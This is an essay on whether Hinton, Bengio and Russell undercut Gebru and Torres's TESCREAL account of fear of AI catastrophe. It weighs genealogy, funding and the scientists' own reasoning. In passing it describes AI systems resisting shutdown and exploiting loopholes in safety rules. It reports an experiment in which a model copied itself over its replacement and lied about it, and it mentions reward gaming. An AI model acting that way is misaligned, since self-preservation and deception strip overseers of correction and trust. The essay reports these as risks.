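# Do Hinton, Bengio and Russell refute the TESCREAL account of AI-risk concern?

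## What Gebru and Torres claim about the fear of AI catastrophe

TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym in 2023 for the ideas that, in their view, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to match or exceed people across most tasks. Several leaders of that race have also warned that AGI could cause human extinction, and Gebru and Torres treat the hope for AGI and the fear of it as parts of one worldview. Critics object that some of the best-known people to give this warning came from outside these ideologies, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard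 textbook. Whether these three scientists count against the theory depends on what it claims, and readers have interpreted it in several ways.

Gebru researches algorithmic bias. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when, by her account, Google fired her for raising discrimination at work. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a historian of ideas about human extinction. In an interview with Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled meeting transhumanism in the mid-2000s and at first criticising it. Torres then spent years as a longtermist working on existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider sense, of permanently losing humanity's potential. By 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*,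 Torres was calling the movement "a destructive and dangerous force in the world". Torres's criticism therefore comes from a former insider who knows the movement's people and texts first-hand.

In a public conversation published as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres explained how their work began. Gebru wanted to write about eugenic thinking in the AGI movement, but the draft kept stalling on how to introduce people. Bostrom alone had to be introduced as a transhumanist, a former Extropian, a close colleague of the leading cosmist, an influence on rationalists and effective altruists, and a founder of longtermism. The acronym TESCREAL let them avoid repeating the list.

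### The seven ideologies

The paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* follows the paper section by section and lists the seven ideologies in rough order of appearance.

| Ideology | Central idea | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond present human limits and in time become "posthuman". | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; a movement formed in the late 1980s. |
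| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can expand without limit, through technology and free markets. | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a rupture in history, the Singularity, after which change outruns human understanding. | The word dates from 1991; Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* from 2005. |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and digital minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
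| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; many who tried concluded that AI matters most. | The blog LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good. | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. | Oxford, late 2010s |

The last definition, which follows the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, is milder because it leaves room for other priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism more strongly, as the idea that far-future effects "should dominate decision-making relative to present concerns". Gebru and Torres mostly mean the strong version. They quote a 2019 paper in which MacAskill and Hilary Greaves proposed that one may judge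 actions while ignoring their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

The reasoning relies on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If so, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in a billion billion (10^-18) is worth 10^40 lives in expectation, which outweighs any benefit to the roughly eight billion people now alive.

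### From eugenics to the AGI companies

Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies drive the attempt to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025) writes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and their funding, and historical scholarship about eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres begin by tracing transhumanism back to eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by influencing who had children. Coercive eugenics led to forced sterilisation, which California practised from 1909 to 1979. Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres describe modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose enhancement through new technology,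 without the state having to control breeding over generations.

Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survived along with the aim. Their evidence, listed by Globaia, includes 1996 messages on the Extropians' mailing list that ranked races by intelligence, and a 2002 paper in which Bostrom named "dysgenic pressures" (less intelligent people having more children) as a possible existential risk. They also cite a scoring system, tested at the Centre for Effective Altruism, that deducted points from people with an IQ below 120. The evidence of descent is direct for transhumanism, since Huxley belonged to both movements. It is weaker for effective altruism, which began with global poverty, because it rests on shared members and a shared regard for IQ.

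Gebru and Torres also point to the overlap in membership. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later helped found longtermism, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong. In the Truthdig essay, Torres compares the overlapping movements to towns that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label tells us anything.

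Gebru and Torres then connect these people to AGI itself. Goertzel co-edited the first book on the subject in 2007, with the stated aim of "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term to him, co-founded DeepMind three years later. Globaia also sets out the money that the paper traces:

- The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.
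- Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early backers of DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, another of its founders, secured Thiel's investment after the 2010 Singularity Summit.
- Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism, added $30 million in 2017.
- Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, of which $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the most famous donor in effective altruism.

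This is good evidence that people from these movements helped to start the leading AGI companies. It explains less about why the race has continued. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached a reported $10 billion in 2023, which an ordinary expectation of profit is enough to explain. Torres grants in the Truthdig essay that Microsoft and Google are after profit, but calls the ideologies the other, "no less integral" part of the explanation. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres writes that the race "emerged out of" the movement and describes the framework as a way to study the race's root causes.

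### Why the bundle holds both the fearful and the eager

Torres groups people who warn of extinction with people who want AI built faster because, in Torres's view, they want the same future. Both camps imagine that humans will become digital, greatly raise their own intelligence, escape death and settle space, and both expect superintelligent AGI to make this possible. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said the camps disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, thinks the probability is very low and calls the development of AI a moral obligation. Yudkowsky, the leading "doomer", thinks death is near certain if anyone builds AGI under present conditions, and has endorsed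 military strikes on data centres as a last resort. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, falls between them.

Gebru and Torres compare this pairing of paradise and apocalypse to religious teaching about the end of the world. Both appear in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that the default outcome of a misaligned AGI, one whose goals diverge from human ones, is doom, but that people should still build an aligned one. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, three months later. On this account, fear does little to restrain the race, because it gives the supposedly responsible people a reason to build AGI first.

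Torres's essay goes further and argues that the fear comes from the hope. For a longtermist, the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be that trillions of future people never come to exist, and the deaths of everyone now alive would be a smaller loss. When asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors to rebuild, because then there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The remark supports Torres's reading of Yudkowsky. But a person could also fear extinction simply because it would kill everyone, so applying the reading to anyone else would need separate evidence.

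### What the paper sets out to explain

In their paper, Gebru and Torres mainly criticise the race to build AGI. They present extinction as one half of the movement's story about the future. They also argue that talk of existential danger helps companies by letting AGI developers present themselves as "AI safety" organisations while, in words that Jaiswal quotes, "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

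Gebru and Torres base their own safety argument on engineering. A system meant to do anything has no defined job, so nobody can design a test of whether it works safely. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise papers and solve mathematics problems. Meta withdrew it after three days, when users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres recommend well-defined, well-scoped systems instead.

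Gebru and Torres write, as quoted by Jaiswal, that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". Globaia adds that many people in the field are unaware of how close they are to these views. This exemption covers people who build AI, but it does not address scientists who hold none of these views and still fear an AI catastrophe.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell barely appear in Globaia's digest of the argument. Russell appears for a textbook definition of AGI, "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", one of four that Gebru and Torres compare to show that AGI's builders disagree about what they are building. Bengio's name appears only in a citation attached to a remark by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Hinton does not appear, but a digest leaves things out, so his absence is weak evidence about the paper itself.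 Torres's 2023 essay deals more directly with the fear of extinction and names none of the three.

### Four claims that readers draw from it

Discussion of the paper runs together four claims that need different evidence.

The membership claim is that people who fear AI catastrophe hold TESCREAL beliefs. Its plainest version would be that Hinton must be some kind of longtermist because he fears extinction. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) comes close to this when it lists Hinton with Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky among "cyberlibertarians" who warn of existential risk. Gebru and Torres make the membership claim about particular people, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but accounts of their paper by Jaiswal and Globaia contain no such claim about everyone who fears AI catastrophe. How many people the claim covers also depends on the definition of a TESCREAList. The Truthdig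 essay first defines one as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later, much more loosely, as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Torres has since returned to the question of who counts.

A different claim is about where the fear, or the arguments for it, came from. Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, read Gebru and Torres as tracing the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement to second-wave eugenics. Gebru and Torres's paper is mainly about the roots of the race to build AGI, but this reading is partly justified. The paper places Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings inside the TESCREAL bundle, and Torres writes in the essay that longtermists pioneered the field of AI safety and that the ideologies explain the rise of "AI doomerism". So Gebru and Torres do make a claim about the origin of the organised movement, which Torres states more boldly in the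 essay. That claim could be true of the movement without being true of a scientist who reached the same worry alone.

The influence claim is that TESCREAL money and institutions made the fear prominent, whoever first thought of it. The Logic's *Doom Inc*, a news report on a well-funded movement behind fear of AI, is an example. Its reporter quoted Torres and sought comment from Hinton, Bengio and Open Philanthropy. Gebru made a related point in the Truthdig conversation. She recalled that more than ten years earlier, people who talked this way were "fringe" and many in the field laughed at them, and then their money became impossible to avoid.

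The paper partly supports the influence claim. It documents funding for organisations that warn of catastrophe, including Thiel's gift to MIRI and $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety. Those two sums total about $7 million, whereas the donors listed above committed more than $1.5 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic in pledges and investments. Most of the funding the paper documents was therefore for organisations building AI. Showing that donations made the public afraid would require tracing them to press coverage, open letters and policy.

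The last claim is the discrediting claim, that the source of the fear is a reason to doubt that the fear is justified. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think the influence of these ideologies "undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, credits Gebru and Torres with showing that the discussion of existential risk is substantially funded by Thiel and relies on "deceptive rhetoric". Bjarnason, in *AI and Esoteric Fascism*, quotes at length from the passages on eugenics in Gebru and Torres's paper and concludes that the AI boom is a neo-Nazi project with no ethical use, which goes far beyond what those passages say.

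Gebru and Torres give such readers some encouragement by putting eugenics in their title and arguing that inherited prejudice shapes the systems companies build. Their argument about "safety" language, however, concerns how talk of extinction benefits those companies, and a company can profit from a warning even if it is correct. Their objection to building AGI would stand even if the whole genealogy were wrong, because a system with no defined purpose is just as hard to test whoever first wanted it.

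## The objection: prominent scientists reached the worry by other routes

Critics of Gebru and Torres cite Hinton, Bengio and Russell to show that TESCREAL belief cannot be what makes people fear an AI catastrophe. In premise form, the argument is:

1. If TESCREAL belief causes the fear of AI catastrophe, people without the belief will not have the fear.
2. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others have the fear without the belief.
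3. Therefore something other than TESCREAL belief causes the fear.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is true only if TESCREAL belief is the sole route to the fear. The argument therefore works against the claim that everyone who fears AI catastrophe holds TESCREAL beliefs, because one genuine exception would refute it. Most causal claims allow exceptions. Smoking causes lung cancer even though some people who never smoked get it too. TESCREAL belief could be the usual cause of the fear, or make it much more likely, even if Hinton came to it another way. If 900 of every 1,000 people with the fear were longtermists, three famous exceptions would hardly change the proportion, and would show only that something else causes the fear in those three.

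To refute the weaker claim, critics would need to know what most people who worry about AI risk believe. The closest evidence is a survey that Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Grace and colleagues asked 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, about the long-run effects of AI. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Small movements of transhumanists and effective altruists are unlikely to account for so many researchers. But we can't infer a person's philosophy from a probability estimate, and some people who put the chance at 10% may not be very worried.

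Gebru and Torres place Marc Andreessen within the TESCREAL bundle, but he does not fear AI. He is the opposite exception to Hinton, who seems to fear AI without holding TESCREAL beliefs.

### Who has argued this way

Several writers have published similar arguments, usually against a different target. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, answers people who think AI companies spread talk of extinction to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. If that were true, he reasons, experts who aren't at the companies would worry less, yet they are "just as concerned as the ones who are". He cites Hinton and Bengio. His argument has the same form as this one, but it addresses corporate interest instead of TESCREAL belief.

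Alexander's other main evidence is weaker against the TESCREAL account. To show that company leaders were worried before they had companies, he cites a 62-page debate from October 2013 between Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. The debate is good evidence against a corporate plot, but for Gebru and Torres it would be an example of a future AI executive discussing the danger with a central figure of the TESCREAL bundle years before he founded his company.

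People worried about AI were citing eminent scientists long before the acronym existed. In its 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, named Russell, Hinton and eight others to answer the charge that people who fear superintelligence look like cranks. The list does little to show that the fear arises independently, because it includes Shane Legg of DeepMind, whom Gebru and Torres count as part of their TESCREAL account.

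Brennan writes that effective altruists commonly accept the arguments about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. This is evidence against treating the seven ideologies as one creed, but Brennan's example is still an effective altruist, and so belongs to the bundle. Brennan also argues that Torres and longtermists disagree about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it": people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, and those who don't think so worry more about climate change. That would explain why Andreessen and Yudkowsky, who share so much philosophy, reach opposite conclusions.

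Brennan also concedes to Torres that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because both assume that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. On this view, the acronym usefully describes the premises of a conversation, but Torres is wrong to attribute all of them to everyone who takes part.

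James Hughes and Eli Sennesh make a different objection in their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that Gebru and Torres treat varied philosophies as one conspiracy and ignore the progressive wing of each. This objection is to the TESCREAL category itself, so it would apply even if every scientist worried about AI risk were a longtermist.

Alexander's public quarrel with the psychologist Steven Pinker in autumn 2026 is more relevant to the discrediting claim. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading the idea that worried people "can't be trusted because we live 'unconventional lifestyles'". Pinker denied making personal attacks. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called most doom scenarios "preposterous" and said that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person. He also said that he and Alexander were both rationalists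 committed to effective altruism, at least in the "original, lower-case versions" of those ideas. Pinker therefore shares much of Alexander's outlook but rejects his fear.

### How the three scientists came to worry

Hinton compares digital and biological intelligence. Copies of one neural network can run on many computers, learn from different data and pool what they learn by exchanging numbers directly, while people have to put their knowledge into words. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio credits this argument to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, and adds that speech carries about 39 bits per second, many orders of magnitude less than a link between computers. Hinton concluded that a machine built only on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman, because its hardware calculates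 exactly and communicates faster.

Hinton reached this view late. He told the New York Times in 2023 that he had thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He left Google that May to speak openly about the danger, as jai recounts in a video script on the Effective Altruism Forum, and said it was "not clear to me that we can solve this problem".

Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing people as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than biased or discriminatory AI, but he added that those harms already exist and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting the remark without that last part. Hinton therefore appears in their paper as someone who ranks extinction above discrimination. The omitted words do not change his ranking, but they show that he did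 not offer it as a reason to neglect discrimination.

Hinton's warnings became more urgent in 2026. On 10 September the BBC asked him whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, and he replied that 10% was not unreasonable, according to 董's Chinese news report *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"). In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November he told Channel 4 News that these "alien beings" could threaten mankind (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). TechRadar used one of his remarks that month as a headline, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*. Hinton's doubt about whether AI should exist at all fits poorly into Torres's picture of doomers and accelerationists who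 want the same digital future.

Bengio has documented his change of mind most fully. He had worked on neural networks since 1986 and thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. Before 2019 he read a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and followed its argument "intellectually", but still believed that AI research was on a good course. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, probably without a fundamental change in design. He had been working on a method for closing the remaining gap himself. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

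Alexander quotes Bengio as saying that he "regretted his life's work", but in his own account Bengio says he never made the statement in a similar BBC headline. He says he felt "lost" over his life's work and had been asking whether his research still matched his values. He also gives a personal motive, a grandchild then 20 months old. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known the safety arguments from books and conversations but took them seriously only when he thought about people already alive, his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

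Bengio gives the argument in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Developers cannot write down everything an AI must not do, so they give it a goal and an approximate safety rule. When the goal is hard to reach within the rule, a capable system will search for actions that satisfy the rule's wording but defeat its purpose, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so the system may also resist shutdown. An AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which might take it from human level to far beyond within months.

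By 2025 Bengio could also cite experiments. In one by Apollo Research, a model that learned it was about to be replaced copied itself over the new version and then lied about it. According to 董, Bengio wrote in September 2026 that AI systems already had the hacking skills and persuasiveness to do serious harm, and that companies' fixes might be selecting for AIs that cheat without getting caught. In November he was still warning of a race in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

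Russell's worry is older than either of these conversions. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". He answered that question in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that AI researchers had defined an intelligent machine as one that achieves the objectives people give it. The better such a machine gets, the more damage a badly chosen objective does, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The machine could resist being switched off even without an instinct for survival, because a robot told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is switched off. Russell's remedy is a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence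 that it is making a mistake.

*Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* quotes Russell's warning of "species-ending problems" and says he wants to make them a central concern of his field. In October 2025, Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely.

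Some people who worry about AI risk now oppose effective altruism outright. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he calls on humanists to take the lead. He is a clearer example than a famous scientist who says nothing about longtermism, because he has considered the movement and rejected it.

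### Which steps need posthumans or future populations

Häggström, a mathematician who works on AI safety, reduces the case for worrying about AI to premises about what it will be able to do and what goals it will have. The table also lists reasons that Bengio and Hinton give, and it separates the claim that AI is dangerous from the longtermist claim about how much priority the danger deserves.

| Step | Grounds | Does it need posthumans or vast future populations? |
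|---|---|---|
| Machines can become far more capable than people. | Evolution produced the human brain by crude local search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. Digital systems also share knowledge faster. | No. It does assume that intelligence is a kind of information processing. |
| This could happen fairly soon. | Progress since ChatGPT, and the prospect of AI doing AI research | No |
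| Such machines may pursue goals that harm people. | Nobody can specify everything people want, or reliably control what a network learns. | No |
| They may resist correction. | Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. | No |
| The result could be human extinction. | A more capable species can eliminate a weaker one, even by accident. | No |
| Preventing extinction matters more than almost any benefit to people now alive. | The number of people who could live in the future | Yes |

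Only the last step is distinctively longtermist, and the three scientists can justify alarm without it. Bostrom needs an enormous future population only to show that even a minuscule reduction in the risk is worth pursuing. Bengio cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which comes to 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. He uses this figure to answer the charge that fear of AGI is a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a negligible probability decisive. In his view, the probability is not tiny, and the losses can be unacceptable without being infinite. A sceptic can still reject the 5% as guesswork, but that is an objection to the evidence.

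Häggström once used the longtermist argument and still thinks it valid, but he now finds it "unnecessarily roundabout" in public debate, when he could simply tell people that they and their families might die within years.

A defender of Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that transhumanists and singularitarians share the table's opening assumption, that machines can do whatever brains do. It is also close to what Brennan describes as the hidden common ground of Silicon Valley. But many scientists with no interest in becoming posthuman assume it too. Alexander gives a plainer version in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), arguing that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will surpass people. If accepting this makes someone a TESCREAList, the label covers most people who expect AI to keep improving,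 and it no longer explains why some of them are afraid.

### Warnings from before the movements

A historical version of the objection holds that the fear cannot have originated with these movements because it is older than they are. In 1863, 20 years before Galton coined the word "eugenics", the novelist Samuel Butler published a half-satirical letter, "Darwin among the Machines", which predicted that machines would come to rule over people. Alan Turing cited Butler in a 1951 lecture, where he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, quotes Turing's conclusion that we should expect "machines to take control", and asks why so many later researchers played the danger down. The extropians' magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988, and LessWrong followed in 2009.

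One answer is that the movements claim some of these early writers as forerunners. The claim is well supported for the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs better machines. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Singularitarians built their central idea on this passage, and Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanist thought includes him. If TESCREAL names a tradition of ideas that later took the form of organisations, Good arguably belongs to it.

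Even so, a later movement's admiration does not show what caused the earlier writer's worry. Good's case also does not extend easily to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics and a public critic of automation and military research. In 1960 Wiener warned in *Science* that if people could not interfere with a machine once it was running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell quotes this warning in *Human Compatible*, and it summarizes his own argument. The book also draws on Bostrom, but its central worry about misplaced objectives was in print 28 years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

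## The counter-reply: money, institutions and inherited ideas

Gebru and Torres can accept that Hinton, Bengio and Russell came to fear AI independently of longtermism, and that Wiener did so before the TESCREAL movements existed. They can still argue that these movements made the fear prominent and supplied the ideas people use to discuss it. Scientists who reached their views on their own may still be heard mainly because other people spent years building an audience for those views.

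### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres denies making the membership claim. In a 2024 "TESCREAL FAQ", Torres wrote that identifying with "one or more letters in the TESCREAL acronym" does not make someone a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who work only on global poverty or animal welfare, and care about neither AGI nor longtermism, do not count. If some effective altruists are not TESCREALists, fearing AI can hardly be enough to make Hinton one.

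Torres's newer definition is broader. In a post of 15 September 2026, which Torres reproduces in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), a TESCREAList is "just someone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview". In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), a guide for journalists, Torres says this worldview is the dominant one in Silicon Valley and holds that people should build superintelligence, create one or more posthuman species and fill the universe with trillions of digital people.

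The claim that TESCREAL drives Silicon Valley's AI race can be tested because TESCREAL has stated content, such as the desire for digital posthumans to settle space. We can ask whether a particular person wants that, and Hinton, who has said we might have been better off never developing AI, does not seem to. If TESCREAL meant whatever Silicon Valley believes, the claim would be close to a tautology, and no evidence could count against it.

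The thesis becomes harder to test when Torres applies the label by association. The guide for journalists lists Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic in protest, among people "in the TESCREAL movement", and refers to AI executives' "entanglements" with it. If someone can qualify just by knowing people who hold the beliefs, almost everyone in the industry does, so it is unsurprising that AI executives do too. A fair test would specify the required beliefs in advance and then count how many people at the AI companies hold them.

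Torres also claims that the major AI companies were founded to bring about a technological utopia, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. This historical claim is easier to check, since founders' letters, pitches and contracts from before 2022 could support or refute it. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle how much the ideology still matters now that profits are so large.

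### Whether the vocabulary carries its founders' aims

Torres's argument about inherited ideas starts with the term "existential risk", which Bostrom introduced in 2002. Torres takes it to mean any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. On this reading, never building the necessary technology would be an existential catastrophe. Torres says this is why Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept the computer scientist Bill Joy's call in 2000 to halt whole fields of research. On this reading, too, "alignment" means ensuring that superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe, so an aligned superintelligence is one that delivers the utopia. Because posthumans would then replace our species, Torres calls the aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", broadly "pro-extinctionist".

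Other scholars support this history. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, add that Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up AGI, and that it turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised a superintelligence could cause enormous harm. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford later wrote most of the early influential articles. Researchers and policymakers still use their terms, including "alignment" and "corrigibility", an AI's readiness to accept correction.

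But a term's history does not determine what later speakers mean by it. The astronomer Fred Hoyle coined "Big Bang" for a theory he rejected, and cosmologists use the term without sharing his view. Bostrom's definition of "existential risk" covers extinction as well as the loss of humanity's potential, and Torres's reading depends on the second part. Someone can use the term to mean only human extinction without having any opinion about posthumans.

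The term "alignment" has also spread well beyond its first users. *Mind the Gap!* describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned the philosophers' concerns into five engineering problems, such as preventing harmful side effects and stopping a system from gaming its reward. Torres could point out that the paper's first author was Amodei, whom Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, counts among the very first effective altruists. Even so, a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase is faulty whatever its designer hopes for in the far future.

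People can also express the fear without this vocabulary. The 22-word statement that Hinton and Bengio signed in May 2023 doesn't use the terms "alignment" or "existential risk". Its signatories asked governments and the public to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wiener didn't use these terms in his 1960 warning either. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes him on the "catastrophe" of "the dominance of the machine".

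Torres could more plausibly argue that the founders passed on their priorities. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety. They find that people in the field tend instead to describe its goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which leaves work on bias and privacy at the margins. *Whose Safety?* describes a similar pattern in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which specify the catastrophic risks that oblige a company to act and do not include anti-Black harms among them. An engineer who has never heard of longtermism can apply such a framework and so act on priorities that longtermists helped to set, whether or not those priorities are right.

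Campos and Schiff also note that only a minority of people at MIRI and the Oxford institute had technical backgrounds in AI, so the concepts developed there may fit real systems poorly. Researchers have since adapted some of these concepts to language models. The possible mismatch gives outsiders a reason to check an inherited concept before relying on it, which they can do without establishing anyone's views on utopia.

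### Where the money went

The largest donor in the dispute is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* puts the funder's grants for AI safety at $336 million since 2014, including about $50 million in 2024. The wiki takes its figures from other sources, so these are rough estimates. By these estimates, AI safety has received about 8% of the $4 billion or more that the funder has given to all causes.

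The Logic reported in November 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and other government departments. Open Philanthropy had also made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian institutions for work on AI ethics and alignment. Most of the organisations behind that month's AI Safety Summit in Britain had links to effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy had also funded the organisations behind both open letters of 2023. The Future of Life Institute published the letter calling for a pause in AI training, and the Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction. The Future of Life Institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, replied that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. That weakens the funding link to the pause letter, but the institute had other large donors,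 including Musk, whom Torres treats as a leading example of the Silicon Valley worldview.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied what sustains the field besides money. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine an undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas also reach discussions the community does not run.

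*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses this study to warn that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy and that its close networks could become an intellectual monoculture. As an ethnography, the study is good evidence of how the community recruits and persuades, but it cannot establish what share of public fear the community caused.

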